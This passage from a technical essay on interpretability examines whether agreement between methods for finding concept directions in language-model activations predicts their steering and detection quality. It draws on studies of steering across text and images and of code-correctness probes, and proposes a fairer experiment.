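and the averages of two separate sets of n pairs have a cosine of about 1 / (1 + k²/n). For k = 3, single pairs have a cosine of only 0.1, but two averages of 100 pairs have a cosine of 0.92. So a researcher could find the same mean difference again and again, and several methods could agree on it, even though it describes hardly any single pair well. Adding that vector would move most activations in a direction quite unlike their own difference, which may be why steering is less reliable in such cases.

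Pairs can also agree with each other even if different methods find different directions. With k = 0.5, single pairs have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, but the discriminant could still be far from the mean difference if the activations within each class vary much more in some directions than in others.

Braun also compared vectors made from seven types of prompt for the same behaviours. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one type of prompt tended to be easy with the others. How well steering worked therefore depended more on the behaviour than on how closely a vector matched the others.

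That result suggests a confounder in any comparison across concepts. When a concept is strong and consistent, every method tends to find a stable direction for it, and steering tends to be easier. Agreement and quality would then be correlated across concepts, even if the direction that agreed most with the others was no better than they were for any given concept.

### Cosine and transfer between text and images

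*Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct correlation between cosine similarity and steering success. The study used three models that generate both text and images with the same weights. For each of eight concepts, including emotion, age and size, it computed one mean-difference vector from 100 pairs of sentences and another from 100 pairs of edited images. It then tested whether the text vector could steer images and the image vector could steer text. A language model judged whether the steered output showed more of the concept.

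Recovery, their measure of transfer, is the transferred vector's success divided by the success of the vector made from the same kind of data as the output. A recovery of 1 means the two vectors did equally well. They left out the left–right concept, which mostly failed to steer, and had 63 data points from seven concepts at three depths in three models.

Across all 63 points, the cosine between the text and image vectors had a rank correlation of 0.38 with recovery and an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.22. If the points were independent, the Pearson correlation would have a p-value of about 0.08. They are not, because the same concept appears at three depths in each model, so the evidence is weaker than that. The rank correlation was much higher, at 0.76, in one case, the transfer of text vectors to images in the model UniAR.

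In another of the models, Emu3.5, the text and image vectors were close to perpendicular for every concept except colour, where the cosine was at most 0.24. The low cosines did not prevent transfer, since text vectors steered images with an average recovery of 1.10 and image vectors steered text with a recovery of 0.87 at late layers.

The recovery of 1.10 is partly due to a weak reference. On a scale from 0 to 1, image vectors steered images with a success of only 0.44 in Emu3.5, compared with 0.83 in UniAR, so a text vector needed less success to match them in Emu3.5. In all three models, the correlation between cosine and recovery appeared for the kind of output that its own vectors steered best. If an image vector is noisy or picks up side effects of image editing, its cosine with a text vector is a poor measure of the text vector's quality.

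Zeng and colleagues compare two sources of data for one method, so their study is only indirect evidence about agreement between methods. They also compare different concepts with one another, so the strength of the concept could explain the positive correlation.

### Flaws that every method shares

Methods that use the same texts can all learn the same wrong thing. For example, a supposed sentiment direction mostly measured message length. Computer code provides another example.

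Ribeiro and colleagues computed directions for the correctness of programs in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For one experiment, they paired correct programs with copies that each contained a single fault, such as a minus sign in place of a plus sign. They tested the directions on new pairs of this kind and on the harder task of picking the correct program from four candidates, where chance accuracy is 25%. The harder task used programming problems from two sets, BigCodeBench and HumanEval.

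| Method | New pairs, BigCodeBench | Real candidates, BigCodeBench | New pairs, HumanEval | Real candidates, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 83.3% | 19.6% | 71.6% | 47.6% |
| First principal component | 81.4% | 20.0% | 65.1% | 46.1% |

On BigCodeBench, both methods did very well on new pairs but scored below chance on real candidates. A researcher who compared only these two methods would have found similar results and would not have noticed the problem. When Ribeiro and colleagues instead used incorrect programs that language models had written from scratch, the mean difference was correct 56.7% of the time on the same task.

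They attribute the failure to the difference between a damaged copy of a correct program and an independent attempt that goes wrong. More specifically, accuracy may be below chance because training on damaged copies produces a direction that detects slightly odd-looking code, and a model's own failed attempts may be less unusual for it than the official solution is. Rewriting the faulty programs in a different style, with the same fault, did not help. The choice of layer was part of the problem. Choosing it on BigCodeBench itself raised the mean difference's accuracy to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%.

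Their other experiments varied the method, the prompt, the token position and the source of the programs. The mean difference generally beat the principal component on both BigCodeBench and HumanEval, but the better token position differed between the two. With the plain prompt, averaging over the program's tokens gave the mean difference an accuracy of 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, compared with 48% to 54% for the last token. On HumanEval, the last token did better, with 65% to 75% compared with 50% to 64% for averaging.

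On BigCodeBench, the source of the training programs accounted for 75% of the variation in accuracy, while the method, prompt and token position together accounted for only 16%. On HumanEval, the source accounted for 18%. Comparing methods on the same programs holds the source constant, so it can't reveal a problem with the source.

### Agreement as a check on errors

Agreement is more useful for finding mistakes in a single computation. If four directions have cosines of about 0.8 with one another and a fifth has a cosine of −0.8 with each of them, the fifth probably has the wrong sign. A cosine near zero could mean that an optimisation stopped too early or someone read the activations from the wrong layer. Rerunning the method and measuring its split-half agreement would help tell a failed run from a real difference between methods.

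This check can raise false alarms. On the utility dataset, it would have flagged logistic regression, which was the best detector. It can also miss errors in code that all the methods share. If that code reads the wrong token for every text, they will all receive the same wrong activations and may agree closely. Comparing the result with a direction from independently written code is a better test of the whole pipeline.

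### A fair test of the link

To find out whether agreement predicts quality, researchers would need to compare directions for the same concept at the same layer, so that easy concepts can't create the correlation. One possible experiment would go as follows:

1. Take a large set of concepts, such as the 1,036 contrasts for which Scherbakov and colleagues collected stories. Divide the texts for each concept into two parts, and have a different writer produce a third part for testing.
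2. Fit each method on the first part and the reference methods on the second, so that their sampling errors are independent. Count methods with equivalent formulas, such as DensRay and the mean difference, only once.
3. Measure all four kinds of quality on the third part. Match side effects when steering, and leave out any reference that optimises the test in question.
4. For each concept and layer, compute the rank correlation between a method's agreement with the references and its quality. Average these correlations over the concepts, separately for each kind of quality and each reference.

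Noise alone could make directions that agree more with other methods also work better, because a noisy direction both agrees less and works less well. Researchers could measure this effect by adding random perpendicular vectors to a well-estimated mean difference, making directions with cosines of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 to it. If a probe with a cosine of 0.5 works better than the noisy directions with the same cosine, the part of the probe perpendicular to the mean difference includes something useful.

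The three views imply different results. If good methods find one direction, agreement should predict all four kinds of quality. If detection and steering need different directions, the sign of the correlation between agreement and quality should depend on the reference, as it does for detection and removal in the two-number example. If many unrelated directions work equally well, little correlation should remain after allowing for noise.

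The researchers could also deliberately introduce a flaw by making the texts with the concept longer than the others in the first two parts, but not in the third. If the methods still agreed while their directions responded more to length, the experiment would show how large an error can be present even when methods agree.
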